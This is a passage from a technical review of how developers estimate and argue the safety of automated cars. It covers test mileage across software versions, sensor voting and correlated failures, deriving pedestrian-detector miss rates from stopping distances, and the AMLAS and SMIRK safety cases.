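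The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90%, which is a belief about how the car is built. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor might base this belief on simple safety channels that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This source of confidence is weaker if the checking layer is itself learned, as Waymo's description of its own layer suggests. Zhao and colleagues also concede that nobody has worked out how to justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. The result of the whole-vehicle calculation is thus most sensitive to the initial belief, which is where evidence about components enters.

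### When the software changes

All these figures apply only to a car that doesn't change. When a developer retrains the detector, F may change, and the miles driven before retraining measured only its old value. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

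Even a steady record of improvement cannot give high confidence in the newest version of a system. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the gaps between past failures, to 51 months of Waymo's test data. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which control passed to the human driver. They corrected the models for their past bias and estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such a forecast helps a company plan its tests, but the latest update may have broken the trend, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

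To count an old version's miles toward a new version, the assessor must also believe that the new version is no worse than the old. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up from Zhao's group, shows how strong that belief has to be. Suppose version A has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to claim with 95% confidence that it meets the human fatality rate. The developer then replaces it with version B and wants to make the same claim.

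| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, B needs more miles than A did, even though A has a clean record and the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe. This is because A started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, whereas B has only the weaker belief that links it to A. Driving A farther cannot show whether B is worse. At 80%, a very long record for A eventually increases the miles B needs, because it gives more weight to the worst case that the assessor's beliefs still allow, in which A is almost perfect and B falls just short of the claim.

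*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about learned components. It says reusing data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a milder change, in which a car with the same software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they set the confidence that summer is no worse at 90%. For a modest claim of at most one failure per 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

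Weather and traffic records can support a belief about seasons. To support a belief about a retrained detector, the developer would have to run the old and new versions on the same scenes, either alone or inside a simulated car. The comparison would have to be sensitive enough to expose a rare new weakness, such as missing more children behind parked vans. A strong result could save tens of millions of miles of test driving, which the old mileage total alone cannot do.

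### BMW's vote among three sensors

Since driving alone cannot prove enough before release, a developer can test the parts and calculate how the whole will behave. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates this with a small example, using numbers chosen for clarity that do not describe the real car. BMW used the framework for a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

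A car has three sensor channels (camera, lidar and radar) and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. A single channel can therefore neither cause a false stop nor prevent a necessary one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first channel misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two, where a detection too late for a full stop counts as a miss.

A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still miss the next pedestrian. If every miss probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test, the average miss probability after it is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). For 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, this gives the framework's values of p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002.

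The vote fails when two or more sensors miss the same person. If the misses are independent, the probability that two given sensors both miss is the product of their individual probabilities. Adding the products for the three pairs counts a triple miss three times, so the formula subtracts it twice:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The pairs contribute (2 + 3 + 6)/1,002², and the correction, 12/1,002³, is negligible. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one missed pedestrian in 91,000.

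If the tester instead treats the car as a black box and records only whether it stops, the tester needs roughly 100,000 stops without a failure to reach 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ by the same estimation rule. Knowing the structure therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. Both tests give average estimates rather than 95% bounds. By the 3/n rule, a black-box test would need about 270,000 stops without a failure to give a 95% bound at that level, and a bound from the sensor data would also require more than the 1,000 encounters.

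The whole saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The framework assumes this in a "first analysis" because the three sensors use different physical principles. In the street scene, however, a parked van can hide the pedestrian from all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason. If a shared cause makes all three sensors miss together once in 5,000 encounters (a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴), the vehicle's failure probability rises to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 19 times the original estimate.

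The test would probably not reveal this, because the chance that 1,000 encounters contain no such event is (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 82%. To rule out a shared cause of that size at 95% confidence, the developer needs 15,000 encounters without a joint miss. Lowering the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ requires about 270,000, the same number as the black-box test. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that measuring dependence directly from a system's operation leads back to the black-box problem.

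The three totals also don't show whether two sensors missed in the same encounter, which the developer could easily record. The second sensor's only miss may have coincided with one of the third sensor's two misses. If so, the vote failed once in the sample, and the estimation rule gives 2/1,002 for the vehicle, about 180 times the predicted figure. The developer therefore has to keep the results for each encounter.

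Salako and Muhammad examine a related loss of detail in logs of a safety monitor that either allows or blocks the main software's proposed action. A log may count the monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Their paper shows that reliability claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Keeping better records takes work, because a safe outcome after the monitor makes the car brake does not show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, using a model of how the car and other road users would have behaved, so each encounter can still be mislabelled.

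### Errors that come together

Separate development does not make errors independent, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on a scene, the scene is probably difficult, and a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when two teams work entirely apart. In the experiments they cite, combining separately written programs improved reliability over a single program, but by much less than independence would imply. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

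Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the independence assumption on neural networks. They first calculated how much testing independence would save. From German traffic figures, they took a rough human benchmark of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, the automated car must be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate of fatal accidents caused by perception is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre, and a direct test takes about 15 billion kilometres without one. Labelling the images for that test would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

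If two independent networks can each detect the hazard alone, each may fail at the square root of the tolerable rate, about once in 70,000 kilometres. Testing each network for about 260,000 kilometres is then enough, which reduces the total data needed by a factor of about 28,700.

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks on small academic datasets of handwritten characters and everyday objects, varying the training data, the architecture and the initial weights. They used a correlation coefficient to measure how often the networks' errors coincided, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation was close to 0.60.

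A correlation of 0.60 removes most of the benefit of adding a second network. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. For a miss probability q and a correlation r, the probability of a joint miss is q² + rq(1 − q), which at r = 0.60 comes to about 600 in a million. The second network then catches only 40% of the pedestrians that the first one misses. Joint misses stay within twice the rate for independent networks only if the correlation is about 0.001 or below. The shared cause in the voting example, which made the result 19 times as high, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

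Gottschalk and colleagues tried to remove the dependence with a special training objective. It could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. They also gave the networks different views, using up to five flat projections of three-dimensional digits as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the reduction in testing that independence would allow. They call their evidence preliminary, and 0.60 is not an estimate for the camera and radar of a real car. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot infer that networks are independent from their separate training data and different architectures.

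Few measurements of the correlation between sensors on production cars have been published, and two papers from 2026 are useful mainly for the mechanisms they describe. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sensors are reasonably independent when low sun blinds the camera but the radar still measures distance. They can lose that independence when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally. Adding sensors of another type would not necessarily protect against either fault.

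*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) proposes judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. It draws on earlier work by Cassel and colleagues, who observed that different sensors often preserve different parts of the necessary information. A radar that detects an obstacle but cannot tell that it is a person only partly replaces a camera. The two-out-of-three formula assumes that any two sensors are enough, so it would underestimate the failure probability of a car with such sensors even if their errors were independent.

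Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle a doubtful assumption, which is to estimate how often it will be false and count every such case as a system failure. In the voting example, this means adding the probability of a shared cause to the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The hundredfold saving holds only if the developer can show, without counting encounters, that the added probability is also around 10⁻⁵. Possible grounds include an analysis of what can block all the sensors' views, continuous checks of calibration and timing, and a simple monitor that shares as little as possible with the main software. In the early 1990s, British guidance for nuclear plants accepted no claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which would have excluded BMW's illustrative figure.

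Component evidence therefore reduces the data needed only when the developer has justified the structure that joins the components. Without that justification, 1,000 encounters with no failed vote give an upper bound of 3/1,000 on the failure probability at 95% confidence, about 270 times the value calculated from the formula.

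## Deriving component requirements from the vehicle's acceptable risk

A developer who wants to calculate a vehicle's risk from its parts has to know how often each part may fail and what counts as a failure. For a pedestrian detector, the answers depend on the car's speed and brakes, the street, and how many injuries the developer may accept. A requirement to "detect pedestrians well" specifies neither a permitted failure rate nor what counts as a failure, so no test could show that a detector had violated it.

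### From stopping distance to a miss rate

Suppose the car in the street scene is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Once the detector registers a pedestrian, the rest of the system takes half a second to start braking, and the brakes then slow the car by 6 m/s². The distance the car needs to stop is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

If the pedestrian comes into the sensors' view 40 metres ahead, the car has 17 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.2 seconds. A detector that processes ten frames per second therefore has about 12 chances to find the person while the car can still stop.

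If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in all 12 frames is 0.1¹², or 10⁻¹². A second detector might find 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians in all frames but never find the other one, perhaps because that person is carrying a large box. The car would then fail to stop in time for one pedestrian in 1,000, a probability of 10⁻³.

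Developers commonly score detectors by average recall, the share of pedestrians in the test frames that the detector finds. The second detector has a higher recall than the first, 99.9% compared with 90%, but is a billion times more likely to leave the car unable to stop. Developers cannot discover this with a test set in which every image shows a different person, because they cannot see whether a miss in one frame continues into the next.

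The street and the speed matter just as much. If the person steps out only 25 metres ahead, the car travels only 2 metres before it must brake, enough for one or two frames. The first detector then has a 10% chance of missing the person if it gets one frame, or a 1% chance of missing them in both if it gets two, far above 10⁻¹². At 30 km/h, the car needs only 10 metres to stop, so the same 25 metres give the detector about 18 frames. The required detector performance therefore depends partly on the speed the planner sets for driving past parked cars.

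According to Czarnecki and Salay, a safety requirement for perception should list what the component has to perceive, which for a pedestrian may include position, size, movement and activity. It should also name the features of the ODD that affect this task, such as lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of the person is hidden. For each driving scenario, it should give a detection range, a time limit and a bound on the uncertainty. Engineers obtain these values from a hazard analysis that considers the crash risk of a wrong perceptual decision. Under such an analysis, the component may miss slight roughness in the road, which affects only comfort, but must detect a big pothole.

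The bound on uncertainty is necessary because no current perception system can meet an absolute requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always find violations, however much the developer improves the system. According to the framework, engineers following ISO 26262 are expected to resolve every error they identify, which they cannot do here. They have to permit some rate of errors and justify it by their effect on the vehicle's risk.

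### From a vehicle hazard to missed frames

Salay and colleagues, who pointed out that no argument linked detection scores to crash rates, also propose a template for that argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim sets an upper bound on the probability that an error by the perception component causes a crash, assuming every other part of the ADS works as designed.

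Engineers divide this bound among the hazards that the vehicle-level analysis has identified. For each hazard they describe a driving scenario in which some wrong behaviour by the car would lead to a crash, together with the pattern of perception errors that would produce that behaviour. The bound for the hazard is a product of three factors:

exposure to the scenario × probability of the error pattern in that scenario × probability of a crash, given both

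Normally only the middle factor depends on the detector. Engineers divide it further by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car moves, such as poor light or an unusual vehicle colour. They then work out how errors in single frames, which testers can count, lead to the error pattern over many frames.

The engineers must also show that each pattern includes every dangerous error in its scenario, and put a bound on the hazards that nobody listed. For the bound, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% uncovered. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human crashes apply to an ADS. That assumption is doubtful because an ADS never gets drunk but may fail to recognise an unusual trailer, so it will probably crash in different situations from a human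 driver.

Salay and colleagues work through one hazard, a stopped car ahead. The component is PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, tested on frames from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The automated vehicle approaches the stopped car at up to 40 km/h, braking gently. If the detector loses the stopped car, the ADS may stop braking or even accelerate.

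A physical analysis and simulations showed that, in the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a crash. At ten frames per second, this is five frames. The ADS also contains a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the probability of 14 or more misses is at most

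Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues measured p separately for crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
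| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares in the last row gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues then assume, to be cautious, that a stopped car is waiting at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart and that every dangerous error pattern ends in a crash. They report the resulting bound as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, that is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours of driving, which no regulator would accept. The real rate could be much lower, because this is a cautious limit calculated from a small test set.

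The calculation is more useful for showing where the bound comes from. Crowded scenes contribute nearly 90% of it, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars there. Their contribution is so large because Salay and colleagues had only 67 such frames, which left a wide margin of error. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same miss rate, the total bound would fall to about a ninth of its value. The first step should therefore be to collect more crowded scenes, but a developer who read only the final figure might start redesigning the detector instead.

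Like the pedestrian calculation, the formula has a weak point in its assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption fair for typical cars, but concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of this kind, the probability of the dangerous pattern is at least 10⁻³, ten times the bound they calculated. Independence also depends on the cause of the error. Rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car differently in each frame, whereas a highly reflective surface distorts it every time. Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and unusual vehicles. To use them, a developer has to estimate how common the unusual ones are, which is difficult for types of vehicle that nobody has thought to look for.

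The template reduces the work of reassessing a retrained detector. The scenarios, exposure figures and test frames stay the same, so the developer only has to remeasure the miss rates and recalculate the higher bounds.

The test also counts only errors that matter for the hazard, so a missed vehicle on the far side of the street has no effect on the score. (Planner-based metrics, which score perception errors by how they change the planned path, have a similar purpose.)

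### A risk budget for each hazard scenario

The linking argument concerns one component and takes the vehicle's hazards and their exposure as given. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* covers the whole process, from accident statistics to a redesigned car. Its examples are set in motorway traffic jams and again use illustrative numbers.

The developer begins with the injuries that human drivers cause in comparable traffic. In the example, a billion hours of manual driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, which makes 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The ADS has to stay below this rate by a safety factor. Crashes that other road users cause by misconduct, and that the ADS cannot prevent, do not count against it. The developer then divides the permitted rate among hazard scenarios. For a brief event that demands a reaction, the injury rate is

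rate of the scenario × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Two examples show how the developer can use the result. A tree may fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injuries is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the developer accepts the risk without setting a requirement. For automatic lane changes, the planned sensors cannot realistically meet the permitted failure rate, so the developer removes the function from the product.

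The third example leads to a requirement. Another vehicle has stopped between two lanes, the vehicle ahead steers around it, and the ADS has to notice the obstacle and brake. Data from customers' cars suggest that this happens once in 50 hours. Without a reaction a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the developer allows 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the permitted probability of failing to react is

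10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car is therefore allowed to fail in at most one encounter out of two million, and its perception has to be at least that reliable. Showing this directly would take about two million successful trials, more than any developer can stage on a test track. BMW addresses this problem by having three sensor channels vote.

#### Modelling the errors

Engineers next describe how each channel deviates from its requirement. For the blocked lane, they use the distance at which the channel first locates the obstacle's nearest corner accurately enough. They treat this distance as continuous instead of setting a pass mark, because a late detection can still make the collision less severe.

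In the pedestrian example, the detector needs to register the person at 23 metres. If it does so at 20 metres, the car hits the person at about 22 km/h. At 15 metres the impact speed is about 35 km/h, and with no detection it is 50 km/h. A pass mark at 23 metres would record all three as the same failure, although the likely injuries differ greatly.

Engineers run experiments on a test track to learn which conditions shorten the detection distance. The framework compares two plans for testing four possible influences: the obstacle's sideways position, its angle, the car's speed and rain. In the first plan, engineers start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, for 100 runs. In the second, they test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 runs, and only this plan reveals that the angle affects the detection distance.

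The example uses artificial data from a known formula, so the reason the first plan failed is clear. In the formula, the angle has no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, so more repetitions would not have helped. Testers can miss a pedestrian detector's weaknesses in the same way if they try dark clothing by day and light clothing at night, but never dark clothing at night.

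During the experiments, engineers record the raw sensor data and the true positions of the objects. They can then run each later software version on the same recordings without going back to the track. Customers' cars can supply data on how often scenarios occur, but they have older sensors, so the developer also needs a test fleet with the new sensors.

#### Simulating the risk and finding its source

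Some conditions affect several parts of the car at once. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop. A developer who modelled the two effects separately would underestimate how often they coincide. The framework therefore uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities directly influence others and gives each quantity a probability distribution.

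A computer then generates artificial encounters from this network. For each one, it draws an obstacle, a speed and a detection distance for every sensor channel, then calculates when the car starts to brake, how fast it hits the obstacle and how likely an injury is. In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 encounters give an average probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a severe or fatal injury, with a margin of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter in 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, more than seven times the budget for all scenarios together.

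The margin covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the model such as a missing influence or a wrong assumption of independence. The published example also mistakenly lists the failure probabilities of the three channels at a tenth of the values its own formula gives, and it doesn't show which values the simulation used.

Since the design fails, the engineers carry out a sensitivity analysis, which examines how the risk changes with each input. The car's own speed matters most, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. More precise control of the brakes would hardly help. They reject two obvious remedies. They could filter the sensor readings less so that the car reacts sooner, but it would then brake more often for objects that are not there. They could also lower the top speed, but customers could then use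 the system much less.

Data from customers' cars show that vehicles stop between lanes because traffic in the neighbouring lane is congested, which suggests a better solution. The engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose the limit to keep the car within its risk budget, although the example gives no risk figure for the new design.

This remedy leaves the detector unchanged. In the street scene, slowing to 30 km/h beside parked cars would help in the same way, giving the same detector 18 frames instead of one or two. A team given only a detection target would probably have spent its time on retraining. The example thus supports deriving the component's requirement from the vehicle's risk, as well as the view that safety depends on how the vehicle behaves. But the engineers could find the remedy only because they had evidence about the component,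 namely measurements of how its detection distance varies with speed.

The framework's performance in practice is harder to judge because the paper gives no figures, reporting only that monitoring shows BMW's system operating as expected. It also concedes that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazard scenarios, so it proposes that a team review every automatic emergency stop in the fleet and switch the system off on stretches of road where incidents cluster.

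The task is also easier in a motorway traffic jam because the cars move slowly in one direction and pedestrians are rare. A driverless city taxi would need many more scenarios, and each important one would need its own exposure data, track experiments and error model.

### Test data and human eyesight as specifications

Once the developer has derived a permitted error rate, someone must choose the images to measure it on. Developers usually split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so the two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the streets where the car will drive. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that the developer and the customer agree on the make-up of the test data at the start of the project. The test data would then serve as the model's requirements specification,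 and the training data as its design specification, which the developer builds and improves until the model passes the test.

Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car supplier Denso and later joined in writing the linking argument, illustrate the idea with four conditions.

| Condition | Share of the data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
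| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The targets differ because the specification gives priority to pedestrians in the daytime, when many are about, and to vehicles on rainy nights. Separate targets also prevent a model from passing on a good average when it performs dangerously in one condition. If the test data contain pedestrians in the proportions shown in the table, the four pedestrian targets average 88%. A model could reach the same average while recognising only 40% of pedestrians on rainy nights if it exceeded each of the other three targets by five percentage points.

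The percentages are examples and do not come from a risk calculation. The specification also allows only two outcomes, pedestrian or vehicle, so it does not cover a person whom the component fails to detect. Its targets apply to single images, so they do not limit how often the component misses the same person in consecutive frames. A developer could fix these faults by deriving the targets from a linking argument and measuring them on sequences of frames.

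The number of conditions is a harder problem to solve. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong for computer vision, and combining even a few of them with times of day and types of road produces more combinations than anyone can collect data for. The developer has to choose the ones that matter most for safety, which again requires the vehicle-level analysis. Conditions on the road also change over time, so the developer has to keep comparing the test data with what the cars encounter in service.

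*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) takes human eyesight as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's either. For example, a tester could add more and more artificial fog to pictures of pedestrians in the street and find the level at which people begin to miss them. The component would have to recognise the pedestrians at every level below that.

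This approach gives the tester a clear pass mark without any estimate of how often fog occurs. It also fits the vehicle rules that compare an ADS with a competent and careful human driver. But it does not derive the requirement from the vehicle's risk. A component that recognises a pedestrian in a picture as reliably as a person would is of little use if it does so only when the car is 15 metres away at 50 km/h. A careful driver who cannot see through the fog also slows down, so driving on at full speed is not acceptable just because people would miss the pedestrian in a foggy picture too. Human eyesight can therefore set a minimum for the component, but the speed, the stopping distance and the risk budget may require better performance.

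### Machine learning or the open world

The pedestrian calculation works for any detector, whether engineers trained it or wrote it by hand. It is therefore unclear how much deriving requirements has to do with machine learning.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats much of the derivation of component requirements as a general problem. It criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for such a breakdown at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. The lack of a method matters less at Level 2, because simple limits on steering and braking exclude the most dangerous errors and the driver can correct most of the rest. A developer might then have to show no more than one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which test drives can demonstrate. Without an attentive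 driver, the permitted failure rates are far too low to demonstrate this way, and safety depends much more on the perception system.

The framework applies largely the same statistics whether or not a component uses machine learning. In the blocked-lane example, the engineers need the distribution of detection distances, and the later steps would be the same if a handwritten radar algorithm had produced those distances. Trained models can fit their training data too closely, so the framework also requires separate validation data and recommends restricting the development team's access to it, so that the team cannot tune the model to the test, even by accident.

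Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the open world and want every safety analysis to begin with the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers would first identify the hazardous behaviour, and only then ask whether an electrical fault, a weak sensor, a trained model or a gap in the specification might cause it. They would then derive a performance criterion for each component from the competency the vehicle needs. One hazard analysis could then serve ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. BMW's framework takes a similar approach and also leaves causes out of its hazard analysis at first.

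Nolte and colleagues add that turning vehicle-level measures into pass/fail criteria is difficult however engineers build the system, and that researchers are still working out which measures to use. But they accept that training data and opaque models bring their own risks.

Those risks affect the most important number in the calculation. Whether the car fails to stop for one pedestrian in 1,000 or one in a trillion depends on whether the detector misses the same people in every frame. An engineer who wrote a detection algorithm by hand can sometimes tell from its rules which objects it will miss. The people a trained detector never finds may share no feature an engineer would think to list, and retraining may change which people it misses. The formula may not depend on the technology, but one of its inputs is much harder to estimate for a learned component.

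The two papers agree on where to start, on what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out and on the need for some evidence specific to trained models. They differ on how far the method for deriving component requirements from vehicle-level risk has been developed. According to BMW's paper, its framework formed the basis for a car's regulatory approval. Nolte and colleagues, writing four months later, still call for research on breaking down vehicle-level measures into metrics for AI components, and they leave risk figures out of their own example. Both assessments can be correct if the method works for slow motorway traffic but nobody has yet extended it to city driving.

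None of these works uses measured values for every step from a component's errors to the injury rate of a complete vehicle. Salay and colleagues use real test results, but only for one hazard, and leave the bound on all other hazards as an unknown. BMW's framework covers every step, but with invented numbers. A developer could provide a convincing demonstration by publishing a predicted injury rate before release and later comparing it with the record in service.

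By the 3/n rule, confirming a severe-injury rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence would take 20 million hours of driving without such an injury. The same model also predicts more frequent events, such as emergency braking and late detections, and a developer could compare those predictions with road data much sooner.

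## Safety cases built for learned components

After engineers derive a permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector, they must show that the trained model meets it and will keep meeting it in the car. A safety case for the component sets out their reasons and evidence. Safety engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test report. The diagram also states the context in which each claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

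### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, explains how to build a safety case for a learned component. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled data before deployment. It divides the work into six stages, each with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that the developer fills in for the specific component.

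| Stage | Claim it must support | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in its stated environment | The allocated requirements, tied to descriptions of the system, the component and the environment |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model correctly express the allocated ones | Measurable requirements and the results of validating them |
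| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test the model against those requirements | Data requirements with a justification, three separate datasets, a log of how they arose, and validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model meets its requirements on internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on training | Independent test results and a log of the tests |
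| 6. Deployment | The system's safety requirements still hold with the model installed | Integration tests in operational scenarios and a log of erroneous behaviour |

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the first stage requires the component to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement would apply equally to a hand-coded detector. The second stage translates it into something engineers can measure in the model's output. "Correct position" becomes a limit on the bounding box, the rectangle the detector draws around a person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

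Engineers need to know the vehicle's task to make this translation well. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that identifies a road sign correctly but gets its position wrong. The detector would pass a test that scored only sign recognition, but if the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, a car that stops for it on the main carriageway may cause a crash.

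In the third stage, the developer checks that the data match the ODD (relevance), cover its whole range (completeness), contain enough of each kind of case (balance) and have correct labels (accuracy). The developer sets aside separate data for the fourth and fifth stages, and keeps the verification data away from the people who train the model. If verification exposes a weakness, the developer may have to revise the requirements, collect more data and retrain.

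The first pattern also contains an explicit assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify this assumption.

### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a commercial driving simulator. The team published its code, data and safety case. SMIRK is a Level 1 driver-assistance system, so a human drives and can brake if it fails to detect a pedestrian. The evidence therefore concerns a much easier task than a driverless car's.

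#### The task and its requirements

The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on both sides, in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

A radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, the system sends the latest camera image to a learned pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a person, a second learned model checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of handwritten rules checks whether the result is physically plausible. The car then brakes at full power. At 70 km/h it covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

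The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking and consider dangerous because the driver cannot counteract it.

SMIRK's developers adapted most of their numerical targets from earlier research instead of deriving them from an acceptable injury rate. They took the 93% accuracy target, for instance, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by experiment that it worked for SMIRK. The limit on false detections is one in every 1,000 images, or one for every 100 seconds the detector runs at ten images per second. How often the car would brake unnecessarily depends on how often the radar reports a harmless object, and the requirement gives no figure for that.

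#### Eight people and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures: three women, three men in everyday or office clothes, a male construction worker and a child. Borg and colleagues ran 616 scenarios with each figure, varying speed, direction and distance, for 4,928 in total. They added 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road, to represent objects for which the car should not brake.

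Each dataset contained different figures, so no one in the verification data had appeared in training. The development data contained two men, one woman and the cylinder. The verification data contained another woman, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This is a stricter test than splitting pictures of the same people at random, but the training set still contained only three people, all adults.

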